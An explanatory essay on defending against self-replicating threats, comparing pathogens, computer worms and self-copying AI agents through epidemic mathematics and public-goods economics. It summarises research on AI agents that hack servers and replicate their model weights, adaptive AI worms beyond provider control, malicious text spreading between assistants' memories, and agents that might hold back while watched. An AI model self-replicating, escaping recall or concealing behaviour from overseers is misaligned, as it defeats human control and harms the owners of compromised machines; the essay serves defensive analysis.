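# Self-replicating threats: when one release can defeat target-by-target defence

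## What do pathogens, computer worms and self-copying AI agents have in common?

A self-replicating threat is a harmful agent that uses each victim to make further copies of itself. The influenza virus, for example, enters a cell and uses the cell's machinery to make more virus, some of which the sick person breathes onto somebody else. Similarly, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a computer worm as malware that spreads on a network by replicating itself from one machine to another. Nobody has to click on anything. The newest kind of self-replicating threat is the self-copying AI agent, a program built around a language model that can break into a computer, install a working copy of itself there and start that copy on the next computer. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the whole cycle in May 2026, on test machines they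 had set up, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

Pathogens, computer worms and self-copying AI agents all copy themselves, so an attacker can reach more victims without spending more. Most attacks take money or effort for every victim. For example, a burglar has to visit each house, and an army has to buy each shell. Suppose that one attacker pays $100 per victim, while another pays $100,000 once to build something that copies itself. The second attacker spends less overall once there are more than 1,000 victims. These figures are invented, and others would change that threshold, but the second attacker's spending would still not grow with the number of victims.

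| Victims | Attacker who pays for each victim | Attacker who releases a replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000,000 | $100,000 |

With only ten victims, a self-replicating attack costs more than attacking each target separately. The costs are about equal at a thousand victims. At a million, an attacker who works target by target needs the budget of a government agency, while one who released a self-replicating threat has spent nothing more. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero for the AI worm they built, because the worm runs its language model on the computers it has already taken over. Growth is also quick. If every victim produces two more, the tenth round of copying adds about a thousand victims and the twentieth about a million.

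An attack can cost almost nothing per victim without being a replicator. A million fraudulent emails, for example, all come from the sender's servers, so shutting down those servers ends the campaign. A replicator on the loose has no such centre, so defenders cannot contain it at a single point and have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues write of AI agents.

How far a self-replicating threat spreads also doesn't depend on whether anyone released it deliberately. A leaking chemical plant can poison people only with what its tanks held, whereas the amount of virus that escapes from a laboratory has little effect on how many people eventually catch it. A release is the first escape or launch of a pathogen, worm or AI agent into a population it can spread through, and an introduction is its arrival in a particular country, network or community. One release can lead to thousands of introductions,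 and a border control, for example, acts only on introductions.

### Joy's case for treating them as one danger

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known early argument for putting such different things in one class. His Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because engineered organisms, molecule-sized machines and robots could all copy themselves. Joy contrasted them with a bomb, which "is blown up only once", whereas one bot can become many.

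Joy contrasted the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor scarce materials, so that knowledge alone would let small groups or single people cause mass destruction. Joy gave the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, who might have killed many more people with the same intent and small budget.

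Joy left computer worms off his list. He had worked on networks for most of 25 years and knew that messages could replicate out of control, but he called the result a "nuisance" that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. He reserved his alarm for replicators that do physical damage. It was easier to see worms as a nuisance in 2000 than after 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya stopped work in hospitals, factories and ports. The self-copying nanomachines that Joy feared, meanwhile, remain hypothetical. Still, his remark has some merit, because replication multiplies whatever harm one copy does. A worm that only displayed a rude message would be a fairly small problem even if it reached every screen on earth.

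Joy also considered defence and gave up on it. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of protective nanomachines, but Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and have side effects as dangerous as the threat. The remaining option was relinquishment, his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which rested on the insight that such weapons take enormous effort to create but others could then easily duplicate them. He admitted that verifying relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would weaken the protection of privacy and trade secrets.

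Relinquishment is an extreme form of prevention at the source, which means any measure that stops people from making, obtaining or releasing a self-replicating agent. A lock on a laboratory freezer is a milder example. The alternative is per-target hardening, in which each person, firm or country assumes that someone will release such an agent and protects itself with a vaccine, a software patch or border controls.

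### Buterin's bet on widely spread defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the best-known recent case for the second approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. He proposed speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, and preferred those that work without a powerful authority. He argued that a more secure internet would reduce the need to invade people's privacy to hunt down each hacker, and that making vaccines faster would reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease.

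Much of this comes from distrust of central power. Buterin saw too many plans to save the world that involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best. A sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), added that the centre is often the source of the risk, and gave as a possible example the government-funded virus research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic. Six months later, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) called for more "armor the sheep" defences and fewer "hunt down all the wolves" ones. *d/acc* does support some central measures, namely legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proves too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. But it treats both as stopgaps while the defences are developed.

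Self-replication is the hard case for this programme. Protecting nine sheep in ten is a good result against wolves, which have to catch each sheep separately. Against a sheep disease, the same coverage may be excellent or nearly useless, depending on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new victims that each victim produces. If the number is three, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. If it is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, even though many unprotected victims remain. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number when nobody has protection and R for the number under actual conditions.

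Buterin's January essay relies on this threshold. It imagines a pandemic in 2042, when filters already clean most indoor air. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to push the transmission rate below one. The disease is gone two months later, even though the other 40% do nothing and nobody forces them to. The scenario is fictional, but Buterin's argument depends on its premise that partial, voluntary protection can stop a replicator.

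The strong form of the opposing claim is that hardening individual targets cannot stop a self-replicating agent, however many people do it. Replication removes the resource limits that keep ordinary attackers small, so a single unprotected point anywhere can let the agent multiply and spread to the rest of the world. If that is right, the only remaining defence is prevention at the source, which may require the kind of central power that Buterin wants to avoid.

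Once a pathogen, worm or self-copying AI agent is released, its spread no longer depends on the attacker's resources, almost by definition. It is still limited by the supply of vulnerable victims: a virus runs short of people it can infect, and a worm runs short of machines with the right flaw. One weak point endangers everyone only if the unprotected are numerous and connected enough to keep the threat spreading among themselves, or if the threat can get through the protection. An unpatched computer whose neighbours all have the patch can catch a worm and pass it to nobody. But a threat that never reaches the protected can still do worldwide damage, since even a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people.

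### The three kinds side by side

How far the same reasoning applies to each kind of threat depends on what it copies and what it needs. For an AI agent, what counts as "itself" needs careful definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica on other machines, without human supervision, by copying its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), application code and runtime environment. This definition doesn't specify how the agent gets onto those machines, so it includes an agent that attacks no one and copies itself onto a server it has been lent. Air and colleagues therefore count hacking the target as the first step, before copying the files and getting the model to run.

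| | Pathogen | Ordinary computer worm | Self-copying AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Its genetic material | Its program code | Model weights, the software that lets the model act, and its instructions |
| What it needs from a host | Living cells it can enter | A machine with a particular flaw | A machine it can break into, with enough computing power to run the model |
| Time per generation | Usually days | Seconds to hours | About 54 minutes on average in one three-step test |
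| Change as it spreads | Random mutation and selection | Little, unless the author issues a new version | The model stays the same; the method of attack can differ for each target |
| Restoring victims | Many recover; the dead do not | Usually possible from clean backups | As for a worm, once no copy is left to return |
| Recall after release | None | Only if the code happens to contain an off-switch | None for a model that runs on the victim's own hardware |

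The AI column rests on very recent work. In the timed test by Air and colleagues, an agent went from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw at each stop. Each of those machines had a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few offices and almost no homes have. This shortage of suitable hosts is probably the biggest limit on such agents at present, but it may be a weaker limit than it looks. Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs its model on some captured machines and uses others only to extend its reach, on a network that included small internet-connected devices.

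Whether a self-copying AI agent can be recalled depends on who controls its model. If the agent queries a commercial model over the internet, the provider can cut it off. A provider can't do this to an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Guan and colleagues therefore call a provider's refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm.

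### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike a patient, an infected computer can be wiped and restored from a backup, so a society can withstand a rate of worm infection that would be intolerable for a disease. But restoring a computer doesn't undo the theft of its data, and patients may die while a hospital's systems are down. A restored computer that still has the original flaw can also catch the same worm again within minutes.

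Software defenders have a further advantage because a patch, like a worm, costs nothing to copy, whereas somebody has to manufacture every dose of vaccine. They can lose this advantage if an attack spreads before they patch. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) argues that defenders have long counted on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known, and that AI-driven hacking has taken that time away.

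AI agents fit the analogy worst because they do many things besides copying themselves, which is more or less all a virus does. Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all. They measured only capability, and their agents copied themselves because they were prompted to. The largest open-weight model they tested refused in 77 of 124 runs. Training a model to refuse is a form of prevention with no counterpart in biology, though anyone with the weights can train the refusal away.

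Unlike a virus, an AI agent may also plan, for example by waiting for a holiday weekend or avoiding the networks with the best monitoring. Planning came up in the dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Vitalik Buterin replied that better air, faster detection and stronger immunity could spoil such an attack if, among other conditions, the AI could not hack every country's defences at once. Abram Demski, commenting under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, thought this missed the point because a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can foresee and prepare for.

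Demski's objection concerns an AI far more capable than the ones in these experiments, which attacked targets that each had a single easy flaw and no other defences. But a weaker version of the objection applies much sooner. A reproduction number measured this week predicts next week's spread only if the agent keeps behaving the same way, and an agent that can hold back while defenders are watching would make the measured number misleadingly low.

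## When does one release spread widely, and how much protection stops it?

A release can spread widely only if the average victim passes the agent on to more than one other target. The critical coverage is the share of targets that must be protected to prevent this. It depends on R0 and on how well the protection works.

Let v be the share of targets with protection and E the effectiveness of that protection, meaning the proportion of transmissions it blocks. An infected person still meets as many people as before, but a share v of them now have protection, which stops a share E of the transmissions that would otherwise have reached them. So

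R = R0 × (1 − E × v)

and setting R equal to 1 gives

critical coverage = (1 − 1/R0) / E

Stopping the spread of a pathogen with an R0 of 5, for example, requires blocking four in every five transmissions. A perfect vaccine achieves that at 80% coverage, but one that is 90% effective needs about 89%, because it blocks only nine in ten of the transmissions that a perfect vaccine would.

| Effectiveness (E) | R0 = 2 | R0 = 5 | R0 = 15 |
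|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 93% |
| 97% | 52% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 56% | 89% | Impossible |
| 70% | 71% | Impossible | Impossible |

The impossible cells are those where the formula gives more than 100%. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011) point out in *Herd Immunity* that vaccinating the whole population cannot eliminate an infection if E is below 1 − 1/R0. At an R0 of 15, which is typical of measles, E must be at least about 93%, which leaves little room for vaccine failure. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* assumes a vaccine that is 95% effective and puts critical coverage for measles at about 88% if R0 is 6 and nearly 100% if R0 is 19.

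The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that protection is spread at random and that the agent stays the same. All three assumptions can be badly wrong, but the formula is still the place to start.

### Why a single introduction often dies out

R is an average, and the first few victims may infect far more or far fewer others than that. If the first infected traveller to reach a city goes straight to bed and recovers without infecting anyone, that traveller starts no outbreak there, however high R0 is.

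The standard way to calculate this chance is a branching process, a model in which each victim independently infects a random number of others. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one victim eventually dies out, and let p0, p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that a victim infects nobody, one other, two others and so on. If the first victim infects nobody, the chain is over. If they infect two people, both of those people's chains have to die out, which has probability q × q. Adding up the possibilities gives

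q = p0 + p1 q + p2 q² + p3 q³ + …

The extinction probability, q, is the smallest non-negative solution. When R is 1 or less, extinction is certain (*Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*). When R is above 1, q is below 1 but can still be large.

How large depends on how unevenly victims spread the agent. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, in a 2005 paper on superspreading, described the unevenness with a single number, k, the dispersion parameter of a negative binomial distribution. A small k means that most cases infect nobody while a few infect many. Their estimate for SARS was 0.16. With this distribution the equation becomes

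q = (1 + (R0/k) × (1 − q))^(−k)

For an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16, an outbreak that starts with a single case dies out about 76% of the time, even though the average case infects three others. About 62% of cases infect nobody. If all cases were equally infectious, and the number of people each one infected varied only by chance (a Poisson distribution), an outbreak with the same R0 would die out only 6% of the time.

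SARS was typical in this respect. *Ancestral process for infectious disease outbreaks with superspreading* (2025) calls superspreading "the rule rather than the exception" in infectious disease. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at around 0.1, so about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of transmission. With an R0 of 2.5, that value of k implies that an outbreak starting from a single case would die out about 86% of the time.

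Repeated introductions make it less likely that every chain of infection dies out by chance. If each introduction starts an independent chain that dies out with probability q, all n chains die out with probability q^n, as *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) sets out. In the SARS-like example, five introductions cause a large outbreak about three times in four, and ten do so about 93% of the time. So if a country's first few imported cases cause no large outbreak, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. Halving the number of introductions from ten to five would still leave a large outbreak more likely than not.

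Whether a release spreads widely also depends on how well connected the first victim is. *Stochasticity of infectious outbreaks and consequences for optimal interventions* (2021) modelled outbreaks on contact networks and found that an outbreak could be almost certain to die out if the first case was poorly connected, even where a well-connected first case had a real chance of starting an epidemic.

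Spread among AI assistants can be similarly uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that keep a memory and exchange files for their users, and planted malicious text that could pass from one assistant's memory into a file and then into another assistant's memory. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, those infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. But 53% of infected assistants infected no one, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files were read by the most others in its run. The exact percentages are only a rough guide because each run had so few assistants.

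### A worm that guesses addresses

Some worms find victims by trying internet addresses at random, which makes R0 unusually easy to calculate. There are 2^32 possible addresses (about 4.3 billion) in the older and still common version of the internet's addressing system. The chance that one guess hits a vulnerable machine is the number of vulnerable machines divided by 2^32. Multiplying by the number of guesses gives

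R0 = scans per second × vulnerable machines × seconds infected / 2^32

Slammer, a worm of January 2003, is a good test case. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected machine made about 4,000 scans a second during early growth, and counted about 75,000 infected machines. If each one stayed infected for an hour, R0 comes to

4,000 × 75,000 × 3,600 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 250

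and critical coverage is about 99.6%, even with a patch that never fails. In other words, at most about 300 of those 75,000 machines could have stayed vulnerable.

The same figures imply that the number of infected machines would double about every ten seconds. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, so the formula works well for the start of the outbreak. R0 describes how many machines each copy could infect while new victims are plentiful. The average machine didn't infect 250 others, because within minutes the worm ran short of new victims and clogged the networks it was using.

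Slammer spread even though the 75,000 machines were fewer than two in every 100,000 possible addresses, which by one way of counting made the internet more than 99.99% immune. A worm that makes thousands of guesses a second can miss nearly every time and still spread. It was also very unlikely to die out by chance at the start. Each copy makes millions of near-identical attempts, so the number of new infections varies much less between copies than between patients, and with an R0 of 250 the chance of the first copy finding no vulnerable machine is practically zero. A worm can still fail through bad programming. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes a first version of the worm Code Red that never took over many machines because a bug made all its copies work through the same sequences of addresses.

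In the formula, the time a machine stays infected matters as much as the number of vulnerable machines. Instead of patching 99.6% of them, defenders could in principle have brought R down to 1 by cleaning or disconnecting each infected machine within about 14 seconds. Nobody can do that by hand, but a fast response is more feasible against a slower worm. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each machine infected with the corrected version of Code Red initially infected 1.8 others an hour. When the worm reappeared 11 days later, the rate had fallen to 0.7, which they took to mean that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. The worm still spread. At that rate, a machine that stays infected for a day will infect about 17 others, so stopping the worm required either more patching or cleaning each machine within an hour and a half of infection.

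R0 figures for new kinds of worm are easy to misread because they depend on how quickly infections are assumed to be cleaned up. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives an R0 of 21 to 32 for an attack that spreads through messages between AI agents, which would make it more contagious than measles. The paper measured the attack's success rate in experiments but calculated R0 from a model that assumes each agent has five active contacts per cycle and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. If operators clean half of them instead, the same formula gives an R0 of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The attack would still persist, with 37 to 58% of agents infected at any time, but protecting about 60% of agents would stop it, compared with at least 95% at the published R0.

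### Two meanings of a single weak point

One careless clinic or forgotten server is enough to give a self-replicating agent its first victim, but to spread widely the agent also needs a medium, meaning enough other unprotected targets to travel through. The strong claim that one unprotected point anywhere lets the agent multiply and reach the rest of the world is wrong because a single point provides only the entry.

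Suppose coverage is above the critical level. The first victim infects R others on average, they infect R² between them, and so on. Since R is below 1, the total stays finite:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Average number of victims per introduction, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Individual outbreaks can be several times larger than these averages. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) works through an example based on Code Red, which had about 360,000 vulnerable machines to attack. If the network cuts off any machine after it has tried 10,000 different addresses, R, the average number of new victims per infected machine, falls to about 0.83. An outbreak that starts from ten infected machines then reaches 58 on average, and stays within 150 with a probability of 95%. No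 machine is patched in this example, so the outbreak stays small only because the scanning limit keeps R below one.

Above critical coverage, the attacker's resources matter again, because the harm grows in proportion to the effort, as it does for a burglar. At an R of 0.8, someone who wants a million victims has to make 200,000 separate introductions, which is still only a fifth of the attacks needed to target each victim individually.

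Below critical coverage, a single release can spread widely. If R0 is 5 and 70% of people have perfect protection, for example, R is 1.5. One introduction may still die out by chance, but the next one or the one after it will probably spread, and it makes little difference where it starts. Fixing a single weak point, whether the gap through which the agent entered or the worst-run clinic in the country, would barely lower R, because the epidemic spreads through all of the unprotected 30%.

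The strong claim is therefore wrong in general, since hardening can stop a replicator while leaving many targets unprotected. With an R0 of 2 and a perfect vaccine, up to half the population can go unvaccinated. But the claim is nearly true when R0 is very high or protection is leaky. If a defender had left even one machine in a hundred vulnerable to something like Slammer, nearly all of the vulnerable machines would have been infected, though the other 99% would have escaped infection. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on who is unprotected and how many others rely on them.

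Each increase in coverage reduces the damage, even if coverage stays below the threshold needed to prevent a large outbreak. In the standard epidemic model with even mixing, an outbreak eventually infects about 18% of the unprotected when R is 1.1, compared with 80% when R is 2.

### When the unprotected live together

Real populations don't mix evenly. Parents who refuse vaccines tend to live near others who refuse them, and a company that neglects one server usually neglects its others. So national coverage can be above the critical level while R within a neighbourhood or an office network is far above 1.

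In *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of clustering on R. They calculated how much more likely an unvaccinated person's contacts are to be unvaccinated than people in the population as a whole, and multiplied R by that ratio. With an R0 of 15 and 95% of people immune, the simple formula gives an R of 0.75. With strong clustering, and contacts as local as in the Chinese survey data they used, R was 1.29 and critical coverage rose from 93% to 96%.

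They then simulated populations of 100,000 people, introducing one case at a time. With 95% of people immune and no clustering of the rest, outbreaks practically never reached a twentieth of the susceptible people. With strong clustering, they did 23% of the time. Both sets of simulations had an average of 5,000 people without immunity and differed only in where those people lived.

Clustering raises the chance of an outbreak most when immunity is near the threshold. When just 85% were immune, strong clustering raised that chance by a factor of only 1.4, because outbreaks were likely anyway. Truelove and colleagues conclude that countries with low coverage should simply vaccinate more people, while countries near the target should look for gaps in coverage. Clustering also adds more percentage points to critical coverage when R0 is low. For an R0 of 6, as for polio, it raised critical coverage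 from 83% to 91%.

Ohio had an outbreak of this kind in 2014, with 380 confirmed measles cases in a large Amish community. Vaccination there may have been as low as 8%, while more than 92% of kindergarteners statewide were vaccinated. *Are all underimmunized measles clusters equally critical?* describes the 2019 American outbreak in similar terms. In Ohio, measles spread within the community but mostly not among the well-vaccinated people around it. Clustering of unvaccinated people makes an outbreak more likely, but it can also confine it. In simulations by Truelove and colleagues with an R of 2, about half the susceptible people were infected when contacts were local, compared with about four fifths when everyone mixed evenly.

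Worm authors have exploited clusters of vulnerable machines. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared about two weeks after the corrected Code Red, picked only one in eight of its targets from the whole internet and the rest from addresses near the machine it was on. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) explains that vulnerable machines are very unevenly distributed, so a worm that has found one will probably find others nearby. Once the worm is inside a company's network, a firewall around that network doesn't stop it from reaching the other machines there.

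### Hubs

Connections are also unevenly distributed. Suppose that in a large network, 99 of every 100 machines have two connections and the remaining one, a hub, has 200. The average is only about four, but half of all connections lead to hubs, so an agent that travels along connections soon reaches a hub and can spread from there along its 200 connections. A hub is more likely to be infected and can then infect more machines, so its contribution to R grows with the square of its number of connections.

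*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) models a virus on networks in which most machines have few connections, some have very many, and no number is typical. Researchers had reported this pattern for the internet. In the model, infected machines recover and can then catch the virus again. The spreading rate λ is the rate at which the virus crosses a connection, divided by the rate at which machines recover. If every machine had six connections, a virus with a λ below about one sixth would die out. In the scale-free networks, where six was only the average, there was no such threshold. The virus could persist however small λ was, provided the network was large enough.

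"Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks" addresses a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most of the viruses vanished within about two months. The survivors had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within weeks, and they never infected more than a tiny share of computers. In a network where every computer has about the same number of connections, a virus should either die out quickly or become common, unless its spreading rate is just above the threshold, which is unlikely to be true of every survivor. A network with hubs, meaning a few computers with very many connections, explains the pattern better because even a virus with a low spreading rate can persist in it at low levels.

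Per-target hardening can still be useful when there is no epidemic threshold. Randomly placed protection would then have to cover every machine to eliminate the infection, but the infection that persists can be trivially small. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula for the infected share in their simulated networks is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)). That is about 7% of machines at a λ of 0.1, a quarter of one per cent at 0.05, and around one machine in nine million at 0.02. On any network with fewer than several million machines, the last figure means extinction in practice. The zero threshold also depends on the network's size and structure. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* derives it only for networks that grow without limit, and *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* notes that when very large hubs are rare enough, epidemics behave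 as they do on ordinary networks.

The other reason is that defenders can protect the hubs first. Fine and colleagues give an example with two groups. Each case in the high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each case in the low-risk group infects one other in its own. R0 is 5, so by the simple formula, 80% of the whole population must be vaccinated. But only the high-risk group can make cases increase, so vaccinating 80% of that group alone prevents an outbreak. If that group is a tenth of the population, this means vaccinating 8% of people instead of 80%.

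Real gains will be smaller, because groups mix and nobody has a full list of the hubs. *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* simulated vaccination with an R0 of 2 and a vaccine that was 90% effective. A household-based strategy reached the threshold with 48% of people vaccinated, compared with 61% for random vaccination and 89% for vaccinating the oldest first. Vaccinating the oldest first may well save the most lives in the short run, but it is a slow way to stop transmission. Fine and colleagues warn that the people at greatest risk are sometimes the least likely to get vaccinated, in which case coverage figures overstate how well the population is protected.

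This helps little against a worm like Slammer, which guesses addresses instead of following connections, but it is more relevant to agents that spread through email, shared files or company networks. For example, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections in one run, and suggests screening the most widely shared files first.

### When the agent changes

E depends on both the protection and the agent, so it can fall when the agent changes even if the defences stay the same. Suppose that R0 is 5 and 90% of targets have a protection that is 97% effective. R is then about 0.64, and an introduction leads to fewer than three victims on average. If a new variant cuts E to 80%, R rises to 1.4 and a large outbreak becomes possible. Protecting the remaining 10% of targets would only bring R down to exactly 1, and if E fell any further, R would stay above 1 even with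 full coverage.

Bacteria did this to the early pneumococcal vaccines, which covered only some types of pneumococcus. According to Wikipedia's article *Herd immunity*, those types became much less common in people's noses and throats, but other types increased until they had offset the whole reduction. Disease didn't rise in proportion, because the replacements were less invasive, and later vaccines covered them as well. Manufacturers kept up in this case partly because the new types took over slowly enough for them to reformulate the vaccine.

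An AI worm wouldn't have to wait for mutations. The worm that Guan and colleagues built inspects each machine and puts together an attack to suit it. A patch is close to 100% effective against an ordinary worm that depends on the one flaw it fixes. But if a machine has four flaws, any of which the AI worm can use, closing three of them leaves it just as easy to infect. Each of those three patches has an E of roughly zero against this worm, and the machine is protected only when the fourth flaw is closed too. The coverage of any single patch would then tell us very little about R. A protection that doesn't depend on the flaw, such as cutting off a machine that starts to attack its neighbours, would remain more effective.

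Mutation also makes coverage just above the critical level less safe. Each infection gives the pathogen another chance to mutate into a form with a higher R, even in an outbreak that would otherwise die out. An introduction leads to an average of two cases when R is 0.5 and 20 when R is 0.95. Both outbreaks die out if the pathogen doesn't change, but the second gives it ten times as many chances to mutate.

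## Is defence against replicating threats only as strong as its weakest member?

Protection against a self-replicating threat is partly a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. Someone who gets vaccinated, for example, also lowers R for their neighbours. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good equalled the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The level of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution, as with a flood wall that lets the sea in at its lowest stretch. The level of a best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution.

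Suppose that countries A, B and C contribute 2, 5 and 9 units.

| Rule | Amount everyone gets | If A adds one unit | If C adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Maximum (best-shot) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under the minimum rule, C's last seven units add nothing to the defence, which improves only if A does more. Under the maximum rule, A's and B's efforts make no difference.

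Defence against replicators involves all three rules. Inventing a vaccine and finding an off-switch in a worm's code are both best-shot tasks, because one success can serve everybody. Lowering R in an evenly mixed population depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, with critical coverage as the threshold. Keeping an agent from escaping is close to a weakest-link task, because one careless laboratory is enough to release it, though the risks from many fairly careful laboratories also add up.

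### Eradication and the country that does the least

Eradication, which means ending transmission in every country, is the standard example of a weakest-link task. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, wrote the condition for it in terms of each country's coverage. With coverage of v1, v2 and so on up to vN, it is

smallest of (v1, v2, …, vN) ≥ critical coverage

Barrett quotes the economists Todd Sandler and Daniel Arce, who had written that success "hinges on the country that does the least".

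This condition assumes that people mix mainly within their own countries. Suppose polio has an R0 of 6, which makes its critical coverage 83%, and three countries of equal size have vaccinated 95%, 90% and 70% of their people, an average of 85%. If the three populations mixed evenly, only the average would matter, so R would be 0.9 and polio would die out. If they hardly mixed, R would be 0.3 in the first country, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third, where polio would persist.

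Whether polio continues to exist then depends on the third country, but that country can't start an epidemic in the other two. A traveller who brings polio to the first country leads to 1.4 cases there on average, including the traveller's own, and one who brings it to the second leads to 2.5. So defence is only as strong as its weakest member when the aim is to eradicate a threat, but a well-protected country that aims only to withstand it depends mostly on its own coverage. The weak country still keeps sending the others infected travellers, gives the virus more chances to mutate, and prevents them from ever giving up vaccination.

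### The incentive to match

Free-riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than one might expect, because countries can't contribute on each other's behalf. Suppose each unit costs a country $10 million, and every country gains $15 million when the minimum contribution rises by one unit. If the others contribute nine units each, a country contributing eight makes a net gain of $5 million by adding a ninth, but would waste $10 million on a tenth. If the others contribute only two units each, it would also waste money by going beyond two, so a group can get stuck at a low level that none of its members likes.

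Hirshleifer concluded that communities underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and underprovide best-shot goods more. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when one person's failure may doom everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ranking in laboratory experiments, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule. Their players took turns, so they could match each other's contributions more easily than nearly 200 governments could.

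Unlike the sections of a flood wall, countries trying to eradicate a disease get some protection from one another. As Barrett explains in *Eradication versus control*, in some cases every country will eliminate a disease if it is sure that all the others will. In other cases, the last country would rather keep the disease at a low level than eliminate it, because its neighbours' success has reduced the number of infections it imports and it counts only its own benefit from the final step, not the world's. A systematic review, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, considers these two situations the most likely. In the second, somebody has to pay or compel the last country to eliminate the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to punish a country that refuses, but it can name and shame, as it has done over polio.

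### The vaccination game

When people in a population mix, each person can rely on others' protection, so free-riding returns. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) analyses the choice parents face when vaccination is voluntary. Parents weigh the risk of the vaccine against the risk of infection without it, and the second risk depends on how many other parents vaccinate.

Let r be the danger that parents see in the vaccine, divided by the danger they see in the disease. An r of 0.1 means that they consider an infection ten times as dangerous as a vaccination. If the vaccine is perfect and a share v of children have had it, the standard model of a disease that is always circulating gives an unvaccinated child's chance of eventually catching it as

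1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − v))

Parents who think only of their own child stop vaccinating once this chance has fallen to r. Setting the two equal gives

voluntary coverage = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − r))

which is below the critical coverage of 1 − 1/R0 whenever r is above zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs.

With an R0 of 15, as for measles, eliminating the disease requires 93.3% coverage. Voluntary coverage is 92.6% if parents believe the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as the disease (r = 0.1), 86.7% if they believe it is half as dangerous (r = 0.5), and zero if they believe it is equally dangerous. Self-interest alone therefore never quite eliminates a disease, but while people trust the vaccine the shortfall is under one percentage point, which a school requirement or a little concern for other people's children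 could easily cover.

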